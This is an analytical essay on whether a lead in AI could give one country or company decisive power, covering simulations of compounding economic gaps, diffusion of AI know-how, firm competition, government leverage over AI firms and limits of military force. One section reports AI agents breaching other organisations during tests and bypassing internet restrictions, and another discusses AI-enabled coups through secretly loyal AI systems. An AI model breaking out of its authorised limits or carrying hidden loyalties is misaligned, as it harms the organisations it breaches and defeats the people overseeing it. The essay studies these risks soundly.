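If the leader's technology makes its human and artificial workers twice as productive, its income per person is at first about 1.6 times the follower's. It rises to twice the follower's once investment has caught up.

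The technology gap can shrink if the follower copies the leader, or grow if the leader uses its better AI to do better research. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 1.5 times as good as the follower's. The table shows what happens if the logarithm of this ratio halves or doubles every five years.

| Year | Gap halves every five years | Gap doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 times as good | 1.5 times as good |
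| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 26 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 657 |

A lead can also compound even when copying erodes every part of it. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology is easier to put to use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are equal, and each would shrink by 14 per cent a year on its own. If each also adds 20 per cent of its size to the other every year, both grow by 6 per cent. If each adds only 10 per cent, both shrink by 4 per cent. As long as hardware is plentiful and neither gap directly adds to itself, the lead compounds when the product of the rates at which the gaps add to each other (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) exceeds the product of their rates of decay (0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02).

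A shortage of chips slows this flywheel, because the leader cannot use more AI than its hardware will run. But the shortage also favours whichever side can pay for more hardware. The leader can spend its extra income on data centres, use them to run more AI, learn from the experience and earn still more. Suppose that each year copying erodes the technology gap by 10 per cent and the hardware gap by 20 per cent, while reinvestment adds 5 per cent of the income gap to the hardware gap. By Sytsma's formula, the lead compounds if the yearly gain in technology from using AI exceeds 30 per cent of the gap in use. If reinvestment adds only 2 per cent, the gain has to exceed 90 per cent of the gap in use.

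### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks will be, so Sytsma ran a *Monte Carlo* simulation, which draws the unknown numbers at random many times and counts the outcomes. Each of the 4,000 runs covered twenty simulated years. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead, and investment was either fast or slow.

Sytsma picked out the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equality in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If it then spent a tenth of its annual income on AI hardware, that spending would be about ten times the follower's entire annual income.

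The gap reached 100-fold in 51 per cent of the runs. In another 28 per cent it was widening but had not reached that size, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years. The remaining 21 per cent were converging. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, from 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment. It barely changed the share of runs that converged, because convergence depends on the feedbacks.

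The one-in-two result depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the rate at which the technology gap shrinks or grows. Sytsma drew this rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so roughly five runs in eight assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself.

| Assumption about the technology lead | Approximate number of runs | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| It feeds on itself | 2,500 | 1,942 (78%) |
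| Copying erodes it | 1,500 | 82 (5%) |

If self-reinforcing progress has a 10 per cent chance of happening and the model's other assumptions hold, the chance of a 100-fold gap is about 13 per cent. Of the 82 runs that reached this gap without self-reinforcing progress, 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware. Only two relied on the development flywheel alone, because a shortage of hardware usually limited the growth in AI use.

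According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the gap also reached 100-fold sooner when the technology lead was self-reinforcing, taking a median of about 10 years, compared with 14.5 years when it was not.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows the leader's research and expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Each policy has a weak version and a strong version, which is three times as forceful.

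| Follower's response | 100-fold gap avoided if the technology lead feeds on itself | 100-fold gap avoided if copying erodes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When the technology lead compounded, strong denial worked in about 25 per cent of runs if the follower started early, twice as often as when it started at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But force also made a large difference, at least in the 80 or so runs where copying eroded the lead. Acting early is difficult, too, because a lead that will compound looks at first much like one that will fade.

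### What the model takes for granted

The model's most important assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so an economy can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work alongside them. In reality, AI might read every hospital scan in seconds while patients still wait for a human surgeon, so ten times as much AI would bring few extra operations.

Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that dominance remains possible, although wider use of AI adds less to income while human labour still matters. But the appendix covers only cases in which AI and human labour can substitute for each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above one). Below one, scarce human labour would limit how much extra AI could add, and feedback that depends on using more AI would weaken as AI became plentiful.

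The feedbacks also keep the same strength for twenty years. Sytsma notes that if followers copied faster as the gap grew, a runaway lead might level off at a very large size.

The upper limit of 0.50 for self-reinforcing progress rests on a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that better software doubles AI's effective computing power about every six months. The calculation then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the improvement counts towards the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals copy its advances. This gives about 0.53. But that figure is how much faster the leader's technology would improve each year, while the model uses it as the rate at which the gap grows in proportion to its size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as its rival's,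 so the calculation overstates how fast a larger gap would grow.

The model leaves out alliances, third countries and war, and it assumes that AI does what its owners want. It shows which feedbacks would have to be strong for a lead to last, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### The case for growth

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train their own successors, is the most direct way for a technology lead to produce a larger one. If each generation were better at training its successor than the last, the leader would improve faster the further ahead it got. But new ideas also tend to become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes twelve months. If the gains in ability outpace the growing difficulty, the next two doublings might take nine months and then seven. If they do not, those doublings might take fifteen months and then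 nineteen, and followers would have time to catch up.

Automating research could also reduce leaks. A laboratory that used AI systems for most of its research would have fewer employees for rivals to hire away or recruit as spies, and it might use the same systems to defend its networks.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, extends the argument to whole economies. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

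Suppose two economies that neither trade nor share technology start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, beginning at 6 and 4 per cent a year. After fifteen years their outputs are 600 and 100, so the larger one's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. If both had grown at the same constant rate, its share would have stayed at 60 per cent. The larger economy's output would become infinite within 17 years, so this pattern of growth could last only until the economies ran into physical limits.

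Trade makes it harder for one country to do this alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded freely with each other, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach about 70 per cent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output grew eightfold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

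No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to learn to build the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson thinks a government might accept that cost if the economy were growing fast enough to recover within months or even weeks.

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and materials, and most of those are abroad. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would use it to build robots in Germany, and those robots could build more robots there. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely such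 effort is one by the United States and its allies, who would extend their controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try it.

### How knowledge gets out

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that moving ahead in AI often helps competitors follow. In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. China's DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

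*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, did this to its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from a competitor that wants tighter restrictions on Chinese laboratories, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation works best for catching up, because the stronger model has to exist first. A company could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling access.

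Some technical leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. Both depend on huge investment and on practical skill that engineers can't learn from a paper. Advances in AI models spread more easily, through publications, online access to the models and researchers who change jobs.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that recursive self-improvement would preserve a lead. Scaling laws, the measured relationship between computing power and performance, show diminishing returns, and hardware and electricity would eventually limit progress. Unless returns are exponential, they expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems start improving themselves. But even with steady exponential growth, a rival that started a year late would stay a year behind unless the leader slowed down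 or the rival copied it.

### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Two countries with equally good models could still end up with very different economies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that using a general-purpose technology throughout the economy matters more than inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this was because the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries, which it could do because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

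On this view, a country could win the AI contest by copying the best models a year late and teaching more of its companies to use them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the writer Dan Wang making a similar point. He doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks China might do better than the United States once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power plants and revives its manufacturing.

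Ding and Sytsma both distinguish the use of AI from its quality, and both allow for a country to pull ahead without the best models. But in Ding's cases, broad use produced an advantage over several decades, and other countries could later adopt the same methods. In Sytsma's account, the leader also learns from using AI and invests its earnings faster than the follower can respond.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish at least five races between the United States and China, including one to adopt AI across the economy and another to adopt it in national security organisations. Kahl's later article, *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), predicts an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which each country leads in different areas. American companies would have the best models and the most computing power. Chinese companies would sell slightly weaker but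 cheaper AI around the world and do better at putting it into factories and machines. If Kahl is right, it would be wrong to picture the contest as a single gap between leader and follower, as Sytsma's model does.

### How large the gaps are now

Much of the available data compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives Epoch's estimates of how far open models lag, including the more specialised results from *Open-weight models*.

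| Ability | Published | Open models' lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General (index) | October 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| General (index) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The two general estimates are too close to show that the gap is growing. The longer lags don't show this either, because they come from different tests. Open models may also be further behind than their scores on public tests suggest, because developers can train their models to do well on those tests.

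Epoch AI also scores individual models. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model, scored 151.6, about eight points below the 159.4 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a leading American model. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on this measure China was roughly half a year behind.

The countries are much further apart in computing power. By Kahl's figures, American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Yet he considers the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for everyday work such as drafting text, translation and routine coding, so the sevenfold advantage in computing power has not produced a comparable advantage in usefulness.

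A lag of only a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, but it compares its eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

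If progress accelerates, a follower that stays the same number of months behind the leader falls further behind in capability. Suppose the follower is always six months behind. If effective computing power doubles every six months, the follower has half as much as the leader. If automated research shortens the doubling time to two months, it has an eighth, and at one month it has one sixty-fourth. The follower would be improving as fast as the leader was six months earlier, but the leader could have abilities that the follower lacked entirely.

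### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Whether a lead in AI grows or fades affects Sytsma's results more than anything else, but it is hard to measure. Using AI to speed up programming speeds up research by less, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 per cent as long as before. Researchers must also wait for experiments to run, and those need chips.

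Researchers' own impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In early 2025 the research organisation METR asked sixteen experienced programmers to work on software they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Companies have since replaced those tools with much more capable ones, so the result is weak evidence of AI's effect in late 2026. But it shows why a laboratory's estimate of its own speed needs an independent check.

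If the leaders' AI were already making their research much faster than everyone else's, other laboratories should be falling behind. Epoch AI's general estimates show no clear sign of this. But a stable gap would not rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up research, since followers use AI too and can copy what the leaders discover.

### Chip controls

Chips are easier to withhold than ideas because the skill needed to manufacture the best ones spreads slowly. The United States therefore restricts their sale to China. Despite the restrictions, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, followed a new idea within months, building R1 by using its chips more efficiently. The restrictions may still limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. Sytsma points out that greater efficiency can close the gap in models without closing the gap in use or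 infrastructure.

In Sytsma's simulations, the follower restricts the leader's chips to catch up. The simulations did not test controls like those of the United States, which is ahead and restricts a country behind it. If the American controls work, they widen the hardware gap, which makes a compounding lead more likely.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. According to Kahl, the reasoning was that China could have "good enough" computing power without threatening the American lead in innovation, while American companies earned money and Chinese ones kept using American technology. He warns that the sales could help Chinese companies spread cheaper AI around the world and build it into their factories. The decision illustrates Davidson's doubt that a leading country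 would make the effort to hold its technology back, since selling it is profitable long before anyone knows whether the lead will last.

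## Does competition between AI companies produce a lasting winner?

The company with the best AI model has changed every few weeks since 2024, mostly among a small group. In economic theory, whether such a contest ends with one company in the lead depends on how much luck research involves, how quickly rivals can copy a discovery, and how much the leader already earns from the product its next one would replace.

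### Why a leader might spend more than its rivals, or less

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will pay more than a newcomer to own the next invention. Gilbert explains why in a survey of the field, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). Suppose a company earns 100 a year from the only good AI model, and whoever spends most on research will patent an improved one. If a newcomer wins, the two companies will compete for customers, and the newcomer will earn 40 a year and the old leader 30. The newcomer will therefore spend the equivalent of up to 40 a year to win. The leader would earn 70 a year less if it lost, so it will spend up to 70.

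In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) reached the opposite conclusion, that a challenger is more likely than the leader to make the next breakthrough. The paper assumes that research spending raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it. Suppose the leader earns 100 a year from the current model, and the next model will earn 150 a year and make the current one worthless. A newcomer that discovers the next model gains 150. If no rival is close to the same discovery, the leader gains only 50, because it gives up the 100 it already earns. Economists call this the *replacement effect*. The leader gains the full 150 only if a rival would otherwise have made the discovery and destroyed its old income. On average, then, the leader gains less than a newcomer would and has less reason to hurry.

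AI fits neither economic model well. Research is uncertain, as Reinganum assumed, but a new AI model seldom makes the old one worthless, and companies keep selling older ones at lower prices. Both economic models also assume that the inventor can stop everyone else from using the invention, but AI companies often copy each other's advances within months.

Experience can favour the leader too. Gilbert describes races in which a company is certain to make a discovery once it has done enough research. A company far enough ahead in such a race is sure to win, and the others do best to give up. If luck matters more, followers can catch up. In some simulations the leader spends less and relies on what it already knows, while the follower works harder. Recursive self-improvement would make experience more valuable and so strengthen the case for a lasting winner, unless rivals could copy the results.

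### How long market leaders last

The first companies to sell a new kind of product have a poor record. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used old books and magazines to identify the first company to sell each of 36 kinds of product, from sewing machines to personal computers. Earlier studies had surveyed only surviving companies, and many successful ones described themselves as pioneers. The table compares the true pioneers with the companies that led when sales began to grow quickly.

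| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market when the study was done | 11% | 53% |

In product categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM entered in 1981 and became the market leader. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building a market. But the comparison is biased in their favour, because a company had to succeed to count as an early leader.

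OpenAI is hard to assign to a column because its place depends on what counts as the product. It led the market for chatbots as that market took off. But if the product is an AI system that can do a whole job unsupervised, sales may only just be starting to grow, and the eventual leader might be a company that has yet to enter.

A long period at the top does not prove that a company has an advantage. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, compared 45 Japanese industries with a model in which luck alone moved market shares. The model predicted that the second-largest company would overtake the leader within fifteen years in about 15 of the industries. This happened in 11, a difference that chance could explain. In another test, on 18 industries where two companies had drawn level, the lead changed hands again less often than luck alone would produce.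 The published version, Sutton (2007), concludes that leadership lasts longer than chance would suggest in at least some industries.

Sutton gives examples of two industries with a stream of new products. Cash register makers repeatedly overtook one another as electronics replaced mechanical parts. Margarine makers also introduced new varieties all the time, but their market shares hardly changed because rivals immediately copied every success. Fast copying can therefore protect a market leader, because challengers have too little time to win its customers before their products are copied.

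### Turnover at the top of AI

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024, and the median model has led for about seven weeks. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

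These figures overstate how often companies lose the lead, because a company's new model can beat its own earlier one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 held the record for more than six months, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them in March 2025. OpenAI took the record back about two weeks later with o3. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap with those for o1 and o3, so measurement error might partly explain even these changes.

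Staggered release dates could produce most of the turnover. If three equally good companies each released a new model every 21 weeks, with the releases evenly staggered, the best model would change every seven weeks without any company gaining a lasting lead. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would not include a much better model that a company had in its own laboratory.

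Customers change AI suppliers less often than the suppliers' rankings change. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build products on AI models for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. It found that 11 per cent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on these models had fallen from half to a quarter since 2023. A supplier can keep most of its customers and still lose its lead if the market is growing quickly and new spending goes to competitors.

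Falling prices make it harder to profit from a lead. Epoch AI sees the falling prices developers pay to use models as a sign of both stronger competition and greater efficiency. It also found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a company stopped improving its models, its customers could soon run equally good ones at home instead of paying for access.

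### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second network would cost almost as much as the first and serve the same houses. Training a frontier model is similar in that a company pays most of the cost before it has any customers, and three companies that train similar models each pay that cost.

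High costs limit the number of AI companies, but not necessarily to one. Suppose customers pay AI companies $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each company must spend $10 billion a year on training. Six companies with equal shares could break even. If training costs rise to $25 billion, all six can still break even if revenue grows just as fast, but only two can if it doesn't grow. Investors have so far funded several companies at once, and Anthropic's valuation of $1.3 trillion suggests that they don't expect OpenAI or Google to take the whole market.

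Fierce price competition could leave only one company in the market. Gilbert describes an extreme case in which two companies with the same technology would cut their prices until they covered only the cost of production. Neither could then recover its research costs, so once one company has developed the technology, no sensible rival would pay to develop it too. This is less likely if customers want different things, such as a cheap model for translation and an accurate one for legal work, because each company can then charge more for what it does best.

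Evidence from other industries is also mixed. *The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2007) found that market leaders in Japanese manufacturing kept their position for about 20 years on average. They lasted longer in capital-intensive industries and less time in research-intensive ones. AI needs both capital and research. Its models also become outdated quickly, so a company that spent billions on last year's model has to spend billions again to stay competitive.

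A market can be closed to newcomers even if its leader changes often. Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that when anyone can enter a research race, the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider. Newcomers will threaten its existing product whether or not it invests, so holding back would not protect that product. On this theory, frequent changes of leader are a sign of hidden barriers to entry. In AI, those barriers could be the need for chips, electricity and money, which would let the same few companies take turns leading while keeping everyone else out.

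### Restraint when rivals are close

Close competition makes it harder for companies to stop for safety. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy, and it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The median model leads the market for seven weeks, so a promise that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply.

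Companies did pause some training later that year, after their own systems had breached other organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

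In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a wider pause in training its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

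These decisions show that companies will accept some delay even when rivals are close. But each followed an incident or a failed test that gave the company its own reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits, regulation and further break-ins. The decisions are weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared. The pauses also did not end the competition, and by November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all releasing flagship models again.

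An agreement among all the companies could make restraint easier, since none would fall behind by keeping to it. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. He also said he would name someone to oversee it, and a few days later he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

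The accord leaves each company free to train its next model as soon as it likes. Auditors could still help by publishing their findings, which would show each company whether its rivals were taking the same precautions. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they would risk breaking American competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. They would probably need the government to approve or order the slowdown.

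### What a government can do to the winner

Unlike rival states, companies have a government above them that can enforce their contracts. A losing company can also sell itself. Its shareholders get money, its engineers get new jobs and the winner gets its computers, so the company has less reason to fight to the end than a government facing conquest. Sales can also preserve a monopoly. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) showed that if companies can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. The old leader may then buy the invention, because a monopoly can earn more than the two companies would by competing.

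Governments can block such purchases. Between 2000 and 2003, American officials challenged 109 mergers and cited harm to innovation in 41 of them, by Gilbert's count. Governments can also break up a company that has already won. The US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 to settle a government lawsuit. Both cases took years, though, and a company whose AI was improving every month might be much more powerful by the time a judge ruled.

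The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much faster a government can act when it is also a customer. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. They also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. They chose the label, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

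Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. In September, Anthropic signed the White House accord alongside its competitors, and it listed on the stock market two months later despite the dispute.

The government could punish Anthropic but did not take control of it. The Pentagon was using Claude in a war at the time, so cutting the company off disrupted the armed forces' work. The disruption would be greater if one company moved far ahead, and a government with no other good supplier might have to accept that company's terms.

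### A company with force of its own

The East India Company, which Queen Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, acquired an army. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with the help of his own commanders, whom the company had won over beforehand. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the money to hire more Indian soldiers and conquer more territory. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 troops.

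The British state still subdued the company. In 1772 the company ran out of money and asked for a government loan. Parliament took the opportunity to place the company under supervision, and tightened that supervision in 1784. It abolished the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. After a great rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army. The directors had always lived in London, where they had to obey British law, and their soldiers were thousands of miles away.

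For most Indians, the change replaced rule by a foreign company with rule by a foreign government. An AI company could likewise be weaker than its own government but strong enough to dictate to a small country that depended on it for computing power.

An AI company might also threaten the government of its own country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without many of the soldiers and officials that past coups relied on. The paper considers coups by heads of state, military officers and the leaders of AI companies.

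One danger is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that follow only his orders. AI systems could also be secretly loyal, if the head of a company had its AI trained to serve him while appearing to obey its users. If that AI helped build later systems, it could make them loyal to him too, including those the company sold to the army. A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. It might then set huge numbers of copies to work on military strategy, cyberattacks and new weapons, and nobody outside the group would be able to match them.

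The argument depends on AI that is far more capable and reliable than anything companies sold when Davidson and his colleagues wrote, and there is no precedent for such a coup. Software alone would not be enough to hold a country, because the plotters would still need weapons, or people willing to carry them. But they might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed in its barracks.

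Competition gives some protection against a coup, since one group will find it harder to have sole access to the best AI when rivals are a few months behind. It protects less against hidden loyalties, which could spread through any popular AI product. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful systems with several independent bodies.

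Some of these safeguards conflict with the government's power over companies. If officials can force a company to remove its limits, they can also remove the refusals that would stop a president from using AI against his own country. If they can't, the public has to rely on company leaders it did not elect.

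## How far could AI extend the reach of one state's force?

A government or company with the best AI can impose terms on other countries only as far as its force reaches. Distance, the cost of occupation and the need for obedient soldiers have always limited that reach, and since the 1950s fear of nuclear retaliation has protected even some weak states. AI could loosen the older limits considerably, but experts disagree about whether it could overcome nuclear deterrence.

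### What limited force in the past

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding coined the term *loss-of-strength gradient* for the rate at which a state's power declines with distance from home. Suppose one state has a strength of 100 at home and its rival, 10,000 kilometres away, has 60. If each loses 10 for every 1,000 kilometres, the first state is stronger for the first 7,000 kilometres but has nothing left when it reaches its rival's capital. If each loses only 3, it arrives with 70 and can win there too. The weaker state is safe at home as long as its rival loses more than 40, the difference between their home strengths, on the way there.

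Earlier inventions made this gradient less steep. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) mentions the marine chronometer, which let ships work out their longitude, and steamships and quinine, which extended the reach of European armies.

Controlling a country takes a large force on the ground. The US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as the usual minimum, which in China would mean about 28 million. Better weapons have not removed this requirement. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the two scholars from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars.

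Soldiers may also refuse to fight. In 1919 French sailors sent to the Black Sea against the Bolsheviks mutinied, and France soon withdrew its ships.

Nuclear weapons added a limit on a state's force beyond those set by distance and numbers. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Winter-Levy argues that the United States cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

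### Which limits AI could loosen

Ships and aircraft without crews can stay away from home longer, which would make the loss-of-strength gradient less steep, though they would still need fuel, spare parts and bases. Drones and automated surveillance could also replace some of the soldiers who hold territory. If an occupier needed only 2 soldiers per 1,000 residents instead of 20, it could hold a country of 10 million with 20,000 soldiers. Holding China would still take 2.8 million, about twice as many as the United States has on active duty.

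Machines would not mutiny, and losing them would cause less anger at home than losing soldiers. Pruet and colleagues interviewed experts who worried that AI could make war less politically damaging and normalise "riskless warfare".

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A state that led in AI could therefore find it easier to use force against most of the others even if the nuclear balance stayed the same, although some have nuclear-armed allies. To gain a decisive strategic advantage by force, the leading state would also have to be able to disarm its nuclear rivals.

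### What a disarming strike must achieve

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The table adds up their figures for individual missiles by group and lists what an attacker would have to do for each group.

| Part of China's force | Launchers | Warheads | What the attacker must do |
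|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 343 | 221 | Hit each silo almost directly before its missile leaves |
| Missiles on mobile launchers | 432 | 288 | Find each vehicle and hit it before it moves |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 | Track every submarine at sea and sink them all within minutes |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 | Hit the airfields before the aircraft take off |
| Other stored warheads | none | 19 | Find and destroy the stores |

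The attacker might also try to disable the *command network*, meaning the sensors, bunkers and communication links that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. If the order never arrived, surviving weapons might stay unused.

Timing matters most for silos, because their positions are known but a government that sees missiles coming can *launch on warning*, firing its own before the incoming ones land. According to a US Defense Department assessment that Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If the Chinese system worked equally fast against such a missile, leaders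 would have about six minutes to decide whether to launch.

### The odds of a perfect strike

Even a very reliable weapon is likely to miss something when there are many targets. If each of 300 targets is destroyed with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each target | No survivors among 30 targets | No survivors among 300 targets |
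|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 97% |

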